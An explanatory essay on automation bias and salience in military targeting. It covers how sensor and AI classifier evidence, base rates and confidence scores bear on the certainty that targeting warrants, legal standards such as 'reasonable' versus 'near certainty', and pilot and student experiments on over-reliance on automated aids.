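# Automation bias and salience in military intelligence: how sensor and AI evidence affects certainty in targeting

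## How machine-generated evidence enters a targeting decision

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces select what to attack and match a response to it. Commanders rarely see the target directly. They judge it from drone video, satellite images, intercepted messages and, increasingly, the output of artificial intelligence (AI) software. Judging how much weight such evidence can bear requires distinguishing warranted certainty from perceived certainty. Warranted certainty is the probability that a claim is true given the available evidence, how often the sources err, and how likely the claim was beforehand. Perceived certainty is how sure the decision-maker feels, or reports being.

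A commander who is less sure than the evidence warrants may let a real threat go, while one who is too sure may attack the wrong people, which cannot be undone. Suppose that an officer approves strikes only when she is at least 90 per cent sure, and that she feels 95 per cent sure about each of ten targets for which the evidence supports only 60 per cent. She will approve all ten because her estimates meet her strict threshold, but about four will have been misidentified. Excess confidence also shortens the search for evidence, since a person who is already sure has little reason to ask for another image or a second opinion. In Kabul on 29 August 2021, US forces struck a white Toyota that they believed was carrying a bomb, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The military had misread intelligence that included eight hours of drone footage, as the legal scholar Shiri Krebs (2023)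 recounts in *Above the law*.

### From sensor to label

The path to a strike begins with a sensor, a device that records a physical quantity at a given place and time. A satellite camera takes still images, a drone streams video, an infrared camera registers heat, and a receiver picks up phone calls, texts and the positions of handsets. Sensors err mostly by leaving things out. Krebs lists a limited field of view, the loss of colour or sound, and malfunction, and she argues that decision-makers often cannot see these limits. She accepts that aerial images give commanders a great deal of essential information, but argues that these benefits easily mask the blind spots.

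*Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (U.S. Air Force, 2021) distinguishes a target's physical characteristics, which the senses or a sensor can detect, from its functional characteristics, which are what the target does and how. Function usually cannot be observed directly, and the Air Force acknowledges that conclusions about it can involve speculation as well as reasoning. For example, a satellite image can show a long building beside a road with trucks outside, but an analyst would have to infer that it is a weapons store, because a grain store would look much the same.

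An imagery analyst makes such inferences by eye, from training and background knowledge, and can write "possible" or "probable" next to the label. A classifier is a program that makes them by computation, assigning an input, such as a patch of an image, to one of a set of categories. Developers build most current classifiers by machine learning, in which they supply many examples that people have labelled and the program adjusts its internal settings until its outputs match those labels. Such a program identifies a missile by how closely the object matches the things labelled "missile" in its training data, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. Older software follows rules that a programmer wrote and always gives the same output for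 the same input, whereas a machine-learning system may give different outputs for similar inputs, and its users may be unable to find out why.

Classifiers commonly attach a confidence score to the label, which measures how strongly the input matches that category rather than the others. Labels scored at 85 per cent may be right more or less often than 85 times in a hundred, depending on how the developers tested the program and how closely the battlefield resembles the training examples.

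It can also be unclear what the number refers to. The ICRC gives the example of a system that predicts with 85 per cent confidence that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank and a threat, and recommends long-range artillery. That prediction contains three claims: the vehicle is a tank, it belongs to the enemy, and it poses a threat. The Air Force separates much the same questions in what it calls combat identification, which establishes an object's allegiance, then its platform type and then, where possible, its intent. If each claim had an 85 per cent probability of being true, and the errors were independent, the probability that all three hold would be 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 61 per cent. An officer who receives only the message cannot tell whether the 85 per cent applies to all three claims together or to only one of them.

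### From label to target list

Analysts then combine the label with other information. This step, called data fusion, merges data from several sources into a single account of an object or situation, such as drone video of a truck and the position of a phone inside it. In the Air Force's procedure, staff confirm at this stage what a target is and where it is. Software now does most of this work. The Maven Smart System, which US commanders rely on, fuses more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

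Agreement between independent sources justifies more certainty, but sources in a targeting process are often not independent. If a drone crew watches a truck because of a suspicious phone, and interprets the boxes in the truck as weapons because of that same phone, the video adds less evidence than someone viewing the combined data would think. An early mistake can also spread through every later function, which Holland Michel calls a cascading error.

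Airwars's *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* traces such a sequence in an openly fictional and simplified story. Software that scans satellite images flags trucks at a disused community centre, and the army begins to track every phone that enters the site. One phone sends a text in a regional dialect, and a translation program translates part of it as "launching soon". The analyst on shift does not speak the dialect and the duty translator is unavailable. Other software matches the SIM card to a 30-year-old man and gives him a risk score of seven out of ten, based on his social media, contacts and movements. The system classes everyone at seven or above as a member of the opposing army. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips some of it and confirms the classification, and a report goes to the unit's command.

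This invented case shows how uncertainty can be lost as information passes from one person to the next, though not how often that happens. The analyst receives a translated phrase without the other readings that the dialect allows. The cut-off at seven then turns a graded score into a yes-or-no judgment of membership. The report that reaches the command presents the result of these uncertain inferences as a named combatant, and whoever approves it would have to retrace each inference to recover the uncertainty.

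In a planned campaign, staff also open an electronic target folder once they have identified a potential target, as set out in *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual for the American services. The folder holds intelligence, planning and legal information, and is stored in central repositories under an identifying code. The target moves from a list of nominations to a list of candidates and, after validation, to the joint target list, or to the restricted target list if there are conditions on attacking it. A separate no-strike list covers protected places such as hospitals and schools. Regional commands maintain target databases for their war plans, so an entry can be much older than the operation that uses it. A list shows only whether a target is on it, so a reader who wants to know how firm the identification is has to go back to the folder, which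 has room for caveats, and if necessary to the image.

### Review, approval and assessment

The staff who prepare targets, known as targeteers, work with intelligence analysts, operational planners and lawyers. American doctrine divides the checking of targets into vetting and validation. In vetting, which is optional, intelligence agencies examine whether the military has characterized a target correctly, and their responses clarify its "risk and uncertainty". The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve vetting for targets that the commander thinks are at high risk of being mischaracterized or of also having a civilian use. They argue that vetting every target would strain the agencies and take resources from the difficult cases. The argument is reasonable, but under this policy somebody must already doubt a target before it is vetted, and a mistake recorded confidently in the target's folder gives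 nobody a reason to request vetting.

A board or similar body validates every candidate target, checking that attacking it would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may fire. Military lawyers advise on both. They can judge whether the target as described is lawful to attack, but they depend on others for the description. Planners then choose a weapon and estimate the harm to people and property nearby, and the commander approves a prioritized list. The crew that launches the weapon works from an aimpoint, normally a set of coordinates. Even very precise coordinates can be for the wrong building, and they don't show how sure anyone was about what stands there.

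At many of these steps, staff may use a decision-support system, which is software that gathers, ranks or interprets information and makes recommendations, while a human formally decides. A navigation app is an everyday example. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) explain in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that these systems may describe a situation by filtering and flagging information, predict events such as enemy movements, or recommend actions, including which targets to attack. One system may do all three. Even a system that only ranks targets affects the decision, because the ranking influences which targets the user looks at.

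A sensor records, a classifier infers and a decision-support system recommends. Each can fail while the others work as designed, so checking one does not verify the others. A camera may miss children who left the frame a minute earlier. A classifier may label a drainpipe in a sharp image as a "rocket launcher". A decision-support system may receive a correct label and still recommend a bad strike because its ranking doesn't account for the age of the record or the houses next door.

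The legal duty to verify a target rests on the people who use a decision-support system, not on the system itself, as the ICRC told the United Nations in 2025. Blanchard and Bruun point out that a false identification by such a system causes harm only if a person accepts it as true and acts on it, so protection depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the system's output. Holland Michel sees that ability shrinking as systems grow more complex. People once handled several analyses in turn, but one program can now merge them into a single output and leave the user to approve or reject a finished plan, so the user judges whether to trust the program instead of judging the target.

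After the strike, analysts use sensors again to check whether it had the effect the commander wanted. AI systems can help, for example by estimating damage. An image of a destroyed building shows that the weapon worked, but not whether the building was what the target folder described. A strike on a misidentified target can therefore pass as a success until evidence arrives from the ground.

### Deliberate and dynamic targets

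How much of this checking a target receives depends on time. Deliberate targets are known early enough for staff to plan and schedule an attack. Dynamic targets are found, or chosen for attack, too late for the current plan. Several allied forces use these terms. The Australian Defence Force adopted them in *ADDP 3.14 Targeting* (2009) to replace its own terms, "planned" and "immediate". The U.S. Air Force warns against equating deliberate targets with fixed objects and dynamic targets with moving ones. Planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets, and a building they have watched for weeks may become a target only when a particular person walks in.

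Deliberate planning for air attacks normally runs 72 to 96 hours ahead. Dynamic targeting may have to be complete in minutes, and it follows six steps that militaries call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. In the "fix" step, staff turn sensors on the object to confirm what it is and exactly where it is. Positive identification, the finding that an object or person is the intended, lawful target, happens at this step. The Joint Chiefs of Staff hold dynamic targets to the same general standards of rigour as deliberate targets, but accept that staff might not characterize dynamic targets in the same detail before the attack.

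The number of people involved can also shrink. When an armed drone detects a target that it can also attack, the find and fix steps may happen almost at once, without another sensor, and the strike may go ahead without a lengthy approval process. The crew's interpretation of its own video can then be most of the evidence. Deliberate targeting leaves more time for review, but its characteristic weakness is outdated evidence, because a file that was accurate when an analyst wrote it can pass every later review after the place has changed. Video of a dynamic target is current, but the people watching it have little time to find out what it doesn't show. Decision-support software may shorten that time further. Holland Michel cites estimates that the time needed to search for, recognize and analyse a target could fall from hours to minutes, or from minutes to seconds.

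Along both routes, two effects can make people more certain than the evidence warrants. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its accuracy justifies, instead of seeking and weighing other information. Salience is how strongly a stimulus, such as live video of a moving figure, draws and holds attention relative to other things, regardless of its value as evidence.

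## How much certainty a machine identification warrants, and how much the law demands

Three numbers determine how much certainty a machine identification warrants: how often the machine flags real targets, how often it flags other things, and how common real targets are among everything it examines. The third number is the base rate.

### What a single flag is worth

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 vehicles use a road in one day, and 20 of them are military. A detector flags 90 per cent of the military vehicles and 5 per cent of the others. It therefore flags 18 military vehicles and 49 of the 980 civilian ones, so only about 27 per cent of its 67 flags are correct. An officer who attacked every flagged vehicle would hit more civilian vehicles than military ones.

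The detector classifies 949 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, so its developer could truthfully advertise 95 per cent accuracy. Most of its flags are still wrong, because civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by 49 to 1. Even though the detector catches a high share of the military vehicles, a small error rate on the civilian ones is enough to produce more false flags than correct ones.

Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

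odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the rate at which the evidence appears when the claim is true, divided by the rate at which it appears when the claim is false. Here it is 0.90 / 0.05, or 18. The odds before the flag are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49, so the odds after it are 18 to 49, a probability of 18/67, or about 27%. The detector determines only the likelihood ratio, and the odds before the flag depend on where its operators point it.

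| Military vehicles per 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 49.9 | 3.5% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |

In war nobody knows the base rate exactly. Analysts can raise it by searching a narrower group, such as vehicles leaving a known barracks, but only if their reason for choosing that group is sound. Before the Kabul strike of August 2021, US forces had intelligence that attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla and a motorcycle. Krebs points out that a white Corolla is not distinctive, so a match with the description did little to separate a bomber from other drivers. The analysts then watched the driver make several stops and pick up and drop off men. Under Bayes' rule, such behaviour is evidence only to the extent that bombers do it more often than people running errands. If both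 do it about equally often, the likelihood ratio is near 1 and the odds barely change. People tend to neglect how reliable a sign is when it fits what they expect.

### When a second look adds something

A second check is worth making because it can raise or lower the probability that a flagged vehicle is military. Suppose a second sensor with the same error rates examines the 67 flagged vehicles, and its errors are independent of the detector's. It will flag about 16 of the 18 military vehicles and two or three of the 49 civilian ones, so the probability that a vehicle flagged twice is military rises to about 87 per cent. If the second sensor does not flag the vehicle, the probability falls to about 4 per cent.

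A second sensor is independent if it is no more likely to mistake a civilian vehicle for a target when the detector has already done so. A second reading of the same image is not independent. If drainpipes on a truck look like rocket tubes in the image, they will probably look like rocket tubes to the next analyst too. If a second reader confirms 98 per cent of the correct flags and 90 per cent of the false ones, the likelihood ratio is only 1.09, and the probability that a flag is correct rises from 27 to 29 per cent. An infrared camera on the same drone might be partly independent. If it confirmed 90 per cent of the correct flags and half of the false ones, the probability would rise from 27 to about 40 per cent.

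The number of screens, hours or people in agreement is a poor measure of certainty. Three or four drones watched the Corolla in Kabul for eight hours, according to Krebs, but they all watched from above, and the analysts interpreted the video based on the same initial intelligence. Checking the licence plate or identifying the driver would have been much more likely to produce a different answer than watching more video of the same car.

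### Why a confidence score is not the probability of a lawful target

An officer can skip this arithmetic and read the classifier's confidence score as the probability that a label is right only if the score is well calibrated, meaning that 80 per cent of the labels scored at 80 per cent are right. A classifier can rank images well, giving real tanks higher scores than tractors, and still give scores that are all too high. Developers can detect this by comparing the scores with known answers on images kept out of the training data, and they can rescale the scores to fit. The correction holds for conditions like those of the test.

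The base rate is one condition that usually changes between calibration and use. Suppose developers calibrate a classifier on a collection in which half the vehicles are military, and a score of 85 per cent there means an 85 per cent chance that the vehicle is military. The starting odds are 1 to 1 and the score raises them to 85 to 15, so the image has a likelihood ratio of about 5.7. On a road where 20 of 1,000 vehicles are military, the starting odds are 1 to 49, and the same image with the same score supports odds of 5.7 to 49, a probability of about 10 per cent.

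Snow, dust, a different camera angle, battle damage and camouflage can also make a vehicle look unlike the training examples, and an enemy has reason to cause such differences on purpose. Many classifiers have to divide their score among the categories their developers supplied, so they can give a high score to an object that belongs to none of them. The error rates then differ from those measured in testing. If the detector's false alarms rose from 5 to 10 per cent of civilian vehicles, the share of its flags that are correct would fall from 27 to about 16 per cent, and the screen might not show the change. Detecting it would require confirmed identifications from the battlefield, which are scarce.

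A perfectly calibrated score for "truck" gives the probability that an object is a truck, not the probability that attacking it is lawful. Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains the main rules on targeting, an object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. By its nature, location, purpose or use, it must make an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) gives the example of a house where fighters once stored weapons. The house is a lawful target only if the fighters still use it for military purposes or are going to, and a picture of its walls cannot establish either.

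With people, the definition of a lawful target is itself disputed. The ICRC holds that members of an organized armed group may be attacked at any time only if they have a continuous combat function, whereas Schmitt and Schauss, like many states, would include every member. A cook in an insurgent camp is therefore a civilian for targeting purposes on the ICRC's view but a lawful target on theirs. Anyone labelling training images "combatant" would have to choose between these views, and the officer reading the system's score would not see which one they had chosen.

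### The duty to verify and the rules for doubt

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Treaties define feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, as Adams and Goodman note in Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting*. The duty therefore grows with the means available, so a force with a drone overhead and an hour to spare must check more than a patrol under fire. The protocol binds 174 states. The United States is not one of them, but it accepts many of the same rules as customary law, which binds states through their general practice.

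If doubt remains about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50(1) requires treating them as one. Article 52(3) sets the same rule for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship, when it is unclear whether the enemy is using them for military action. Schmitt and Schauss consider it self-evident that doubt can also bar an attack on other objects, which would include the truck on the road.

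Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough. Read literally, "in case of doubt" would forbid almost every attack, and states have never applied it that way. The diplomats who drafted the Protocol between 1974 and 1977 considered more precise wording. Belgium and the United Kingdom proposed that the presumption last until there were reasonable grounds to think the person was about to commit a hostile act, and Australia proposed that it last until somebody had established the person's status. The conference rejected both proposals.

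Governments and courts have since filled the gap with standards of reasonableness. Under the British military manual, a person gets the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is "substantial", and this rule does not override a commander's duty to protect her troops. In the Galić case in 2003, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that attacking a person is unlawful when it is not reasonable to believe, in the attacker's circumstances and with the attacker's information, that the person is a combatant. A group of experts on air and missile warfare similarly asked how much doubt would make a reasonable attacker hold back. Under this standard, often called the reasonable-commander test, a commander who kills civilians by mistake has not necessarily broken the law, and guessing correctly that someone is a combatant does not by itself make an attack lawful.

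In its 2015 *Law of War Manual*, the US Defense Department denied that customary law required a presumption of protected status because, The Intercept (2015) reported, it might demand more certainty than war allows. The department reversed this position in July 2023. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise, but they may still attack with "some doubt" if they act in good faith and take feasible precautions. Schmitt, in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), welcomes the change but acknowledges his colleagues' worry that the word "presumption" could make soldiers too cautious. He thinks the difficult question is still when doubt makes an attack unreasonable.

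### "Reasonable certainty" and "near certainty"

Armed forces have used their own phrases to describe how certain an attacker must be. The rules for American forces in Afghanistan and Iraq required positive identification, defined as "reasonable certainty" that the proposed target was a legitimate military target. Israel also used "reasonable certainty" to describe its practice in Gaza in 2014. Schmitt and Schauss object that the word "positive" suggests a fixed, high threshold that the definition does not contain.

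"Near certainty" began as a presidential policy for counterterrorism strikes outside active war zones. In May 2013 the Obama White House required near certainty, except in extraordinary circumstances, that the person targeted was the lawful target and was at the strike site. It also required near certainty that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. According to PBS, Obama's spokesman maintained that these standards exceeded what the law required, but Adams and Goodman argue that the law itself may require near certainty when senior officials have weeks to decide, ample intelligence and several chances to strike.

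President Trump replaced the policy with *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017), which still required near certainty that non-combatants would be unharmed but allowed variations. The government redacted the level of certainty required for the target's presence, which press reports gave as "reasonable certainty". According to Middle East Eye, officials told the New York Times that the administration often made exceptions, and that it accepted reasonable certainty where the civilians at risk were adult men. President Biden tightened the rules in October 2022 with the *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, which required near certainty both that a named individual was a member of an approved terrorist group and that non-combatants would be unharmed.

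The requirement about membership closed a gap because, as Adams and Goodman point out, certainty about a target's presence concerns only whether a particular person is there, not whether he is a fighter. A drone crew may be nearly certain that it is watching the right man even when the evidence that put him on the list is weak.

On 30 January 2025 Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum and reinstated his own 2017 rules, which have governed such strikes since, according to the White House's *Use of Military Force and Related National Security Operations* (2026). In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that further eased constraints on commanders, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. These rules cover counterterrorism operations and do not set the standard for a war against another state. The Pentagon revised its general targeting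 doctrine in April 2026 but has not released the text, and only the 2018 edition is public, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the revision changed what counts as positive identification.

None of these governments has attached a percentage to either phrase. "Near" demands more than "reasonable", but how much more is unclear. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, has called even "near certainty" vague and permissive.

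### Whether the law sets a level, and whether it should be a number

Lawyers disagree about whether a required level of certainty exists at all. Schmitt and Schauss deny that there is a single threshold and argue that the more valuable the target, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept. They set this out as an inequality:

value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × probability of causing it

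The probability of achieving the effect depends on the chance that the identification is right, the chance that the weapon destroys the target, and how closely that destruction is tied to the result the commander wants. The probability of unintended harm is the chance that the identification is wrong multiplied by the chance that the weapon causes death or damage.

If the weapon works equally well whether or not the identification is right, and destroying a real target always brings the desired result, the inequality reduces to requiring that the odds of a correct identification exceed the value of the unintended harm divided by the value of the effect. If killing the civilians by mistake would be ten times as bad as destroying the target would be good, the attacker needs odds above 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91 per cent. If the two are equally weighty, the probability must exceed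 50 per cent, and if the target is worth four times the harm, it must exceed 20 per cent. On this reasoning, a single flag from the detector, at 27 per cent, could justify attacking a vehicle that is probably civilian, provided that the target would be worth more than about 2.7 times the harm.

Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying the formula mechanically, since nobody can put a number on these values. But even without numbers, if a target's value can always make up for doubt, the presumption of civilian status fails when the attacker most wants to strike. Schmitt and the lawyers Oona Hathaway and Marty Lederman had proposed a stricter minimum in 2016. They wanted the Defense Department to recognize that the presumption holds whenever most of the evidence points to civilian status, or whenever the officer is "not fairly confident" that the person is a lawful target. That minimum would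 rule out an attack based only on the single flag, however valuable the target.

The legal scholar Adil Haque also sets a minimum. An attacker must reasonably believe that the person is a combatant, which requires evidence that clearly outweighs the contrary evidence and is substantial enough to justify forming a belief at all. Above that minimum, the required certainty rises as the target's military value falls, because Haque considers it worse to kill an innocent person than to spare a dangerous one who may kill. Geoffrey Corn, a former US Army lawyer, borrows graded standards from American constitutional law on searches. He would require reasonable suspicion for enemy soldiers and equipment, probable cause for objects normally in civilian use, a preponderance of the evidence for civilians who take part in fighting, and something like clear and convincing proof for irregular fighters outside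 a combat zone.

Schmitt and Schauss reply that Haque brings in moral philosophy from outside the law and that Corn's tiers are too rigid for the way states describe the rule. Their account of current law is stronger, because the ICRC's 2009 guidance ties the standard of doubt to the certainty an attacker can reasonably achieve in the circumstances, given the intelligence available, the urgency, and the harm a mistake would cause. But a minimum level of certainty combined with a sliding scale would be a more defensible rule. It would keep the flexibility all of these writers want and prevent the attacker's own estimate of a target's worth from removing the protection altogether.

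A numerical standard would go further, and the best argument for one is that investigators could check it. If officers approve strikes at a stated 95 per cent certainty, about one identification in twenty should be wrong, and investigators can count whether the real figure is one in twenty or one in three. They cannot do this for "reasonable certainty", which two officers may take to mean very different probabilities without ever discovering it. A machine's error rates are already numbers, so a numerical standard would also require someone to combine them with a base rate before approving a strike.

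Opponents of a numerical threshold can answer that the numbers used to calculate certainty would often be invented. The base rate is a guess, nobody has measured how far the sources depend on one another, and a figure built from guesses looks more exact than it is. A required 90 per cent would also tempt staff to treat a classifier's score of 90 as enough. Any single figure would be too strict for a soldier with two seconds to decide and too lax for a planner with two weeks. For this reason Lt. Col. John Merriam, quoted by Adams and Goodman, rejects any fixed amount of evidence.

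The objections to putting a number in the law are strong, but they are weaker when staff use numbers in practice for deliberate targets that software has helped to identify. In those cases the staff have time, developers can measure the software's error rates, and a commander would learn more from a range such as "between 20 and 60 per cent, depending on the base rate" than from a phrase.

### Whether vague standards let biased readings through

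Krebs argues that the law's loose standards of proof were already a weakness and that aerial imagery makes it worse. Automation bias and salience, she argues, can lead decision-makers to a sincere "reasonable belief" that the evidence does not support. She notes that the Defense Department's 2023 manual mentions visual identification from surveillance platforms as a feasible way to verify a target, which treats more imagery as a way to resolve doubt.

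Her best example is the Israeli attack of July 2014 that killed four children on a beach in Gaza. Relying on video, drone operators identified the children as Hamas operatives. Israeli authorities later cited the use of visual aids as evidence that the forces had checked for civilians. The same video was therefore used both to identify a threat and to verify that identification. In the Kabul case, US Central Command attributed the misidentification partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence to fit what one already believes. It still called the errors "unavoidable given the circumstances", and the military concluded that the strike had broken no law.

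Biased readings passed as sufficient in these cases, but the cases do not show that the vagueness of the standard was the reason. One of the Kabul analysts told investigators, "I felt confident that we made the right decision", and someone who feels that way would probably have declared a 95 per cent threshold met as readily as a reasonable belief. A stricter standard makes a difference only when the people applying it have doubts. Krebs concedes much of this in Articles of War's *Through the Drone Looking Glass*, where she writes that unconscious biases could distort decision-makers' certainty even if the standard were clear. She also describes Adams and Goodman as supporters of "near certainty" over "reasonable certainty", but they conclude in Just Security that the label matters less than what an attacker can find out in the circumstances.

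The evidence is also too thin to show how much the wording of the legal standard matters. Krebs examined four operations, all of which ended in acknowledged mistakes, and she calls her evidence anecdotal. A test would have to compare strikes made under looser and stricter standards. According to an essay in Just Security, the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated more than 100 coalition airstrikes in northern Iraq between April 2016 and June 2017 and found that one in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. They attributed many of the deaths to flawed or outdated intelligence that led to civilians being mistaken for combatants. Their work suggests that official investigations miss most such errors, but it does not show which legal standard would have prevented them.

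Krebs's criticism is more convincing when aimed at the duty to verify. In the 66 partly redacted pages that Central Command released on Kabul, she found no sign that anyone had tried to check the licence plate, identify the driver or cross-check the car against other sources. After the approval, a report arrived that the attackers would wait until the next day, but those involved set it aside because they did not want to lose sight of the car. A reviewer can fault those omissions without deciding whether the law requires 60 or 95 per cent certainty or relying on how sure the analysts felt. They would still have to decide what was "feasible" during eight hours of surveillance, a word the law leaves almost as vague as "doubt".

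## Automation bias: what it is and how it was found

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in 1996, in work on how pilots use cockpit computers. They applied it to the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Automation Bias*, a 1998 paper by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, kept that wording. A cue is anything a machine presents to its user, such as an alarm, a label or a recommendation. A heuristic is a mental shortcut, which in this case means accepting the cue without examining the evidence for it.

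The shortcut can lead to an omission error, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, an analyst might examine only the buildings that software has marked and miss an ambulance bay behind an unmarked one. It can also lead to a commission error, in which a person acts on wrong machine advice even though contrary information was available. For example, an officer might accept the label "rocket launcher" when a second camera clearly shows a drainpipe.

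### Where reliance becomes bias

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, count an error as automation bias only if the person had access to evidence that could have corrected it. A pilot shows automation bias if he follows a wrong navigation instruction that his flight instruments visibly contradict, but not if he had no other information. They also exclude errors made under an unreasonable workload. That exclusion makes sense for assigning blame, but it is less useful for predicting errors, since an overloaded analyst and a careless one may approve the same false label for the same psychological reason.

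Read literally, the 1996 definition covers every use of a machine as a shortcut, including sensible ones. For example, it covers a driver in an unfamiliar city who follows a good navigation app instead of vigilantly seeking information, even though the app usually gets her to her destination. The term is therefore useful only for reliance beyond what the aid's accuracy justifies. Reliance up to that point is justified, even when the aid turns out to be wrong.

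People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject machine advice they should follow. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research showing that people do this after seeing a program err, even when the program outperforms human judgment. For example, a commander might ignore a reliable warning about civilians because the software was wrong last week.

Complacency is too little monitoring of an automated system. It concerns attention, whereas automation bias concerns the decision that follows, so an operator can be complacent for a whole shift without making an error if the system doesn't fail. Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new evidence to fit an existing belief, whatever the source of that belief. In the Kabul strike, the belief came from earlier intelligence, which need not have involved a machine. Automation bias and confirmation bias can combine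 when an analyst accepts a machine's label and then interprets later evidence to fit it.

### The student experiment

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether an aid makes people less vigilant in an experiment published in 1999. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, 80 students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, while also having to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. These events happened 100 times in all.

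Half the students had a computerized aid that announced these events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reported that the experimenters told both groups their instruments were always right. The experimenters also warned the aided group that the aid could fail in both ways.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
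|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to the 12 events on which the aid failed (by subtraction) | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| Events missed, out of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |

The aid improved the students' overall scores, but it caused errors that students without it hardly ever made. Aided students missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, while unaided students missed 3 per cent of the same events. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65 per cent, even though a gauge or map on the same screen contradicted each one. Nine of the 39 students in this analysis followed all six, and one followed none.

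Both groups faced the same events, so general carelessness cannot explain the difference. It is unclear why the unaided students responded correctly to about 82 per cent of the ordinary events but to nearly all of the twelve on which the aid failed. The twelve may have been easier, since fewer of them involved a single gauge. But even if the unaided students had missed 18 per cent of the six unannounced events, they would have missed about one, compared with 2.4 for the aided students.

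The aided students underestimated the aid, estimating that it announced 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. Telling users that a system is imperfect, or hearing them agree, therefore gives little assurance that they will check it.

### When relying on a good aid is rational

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to psychologists inferring complacency from missed failures. They argued that someone with several things to watch should look less often at a system that seldom fails, and that even a person who divides her attention as well as possible will miss some failures. To call her complacent, psychologists would have to show that she looked less often than she should have.

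By the same argument, errors made by following an aid do not by themselves prove automation bias. Suppose that an aid answers a yes-or-no question correctly 95 times in 100 and a person does so 80 times in 100. If she always follows the aid, she will make 5 errors instead of 20. If their mistakes are independent, she and the aid will disagree in 23 of the 100 cases, and the aid will be right in 19 of those. In the other four, following the aid means overruling her own correct judgment. An experimenter could count those four cases as commission errors, but the person could avoid them only if something distinguished them from the other 19, such as an unusually clear image.

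The objection has some force against the student experiment. The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, so a student who followed it blindly would have scored 88, more than the average student without it. The aided group scored 88.7. That score gives no reason to think they would have done better by ignoring the aid.

The evidence for bias comes from the twelve failures. The students knew that the instruments were always right and the aid was not, and they could check its advice at a glance. They also don't appear to have put the effort they saved to good use, since they were no better at the joystick task than the unaided group and found the work just as difficult. But nobody measured what they would have lost by checking more on the other 88 events, so the experiment does not show exactly how much reliance would have been best.

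Researchers can distinguish automation bias from sensible reliance in three ways. They can compare people with and without an aid on the same events, as Skitka and her colleagues did. They can record which information people look at before accepting advice and compare it with the information needed to confirm that advice with reasonable effort. They can also change the aid's accuracy and see whether people change how much they rely on it. Someone who relies on an aid just as heavily after its known error rate has doubled probably relied on it too much in at least one condition.

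What counts as a reasonable cost depends on the harm a mistake would do. If a check never turns a right answer into a wrong one, it is worth making when

probability that the aid is wrong × probability that the check reveals it × harm of the error > cost of the check

If an aid is wrong 5 per cent of the time and a check catches 80 per cent of its mistakes, checking is worthwhile when the harm from a mistake is more than 25 times the burden of checking. A driver would rarely gain from checking every turn against a map. A mistaken strike does so much harm that spending a few minutes checking a second source would be worthwhile even if the aid were wrong only once in a thousand times, unless the delay were dangerous.

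Whether it is rational to rely on a system also depends on how accurate the particular output is. It might be reasonable to rely on the hypothetical vehicle detector to clear civilian vehicles, but it would not be reasonable to rely on it to attack the vehicles it flagged, because most of its flags were false.

### Pilots and the engine that was not on fire

Professional pilots make these errors too. In 1992, Mosier and two colleagues simulated an engine fire in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75 per cent of the pilots using it shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25 per cent of those using a traditional checklist.

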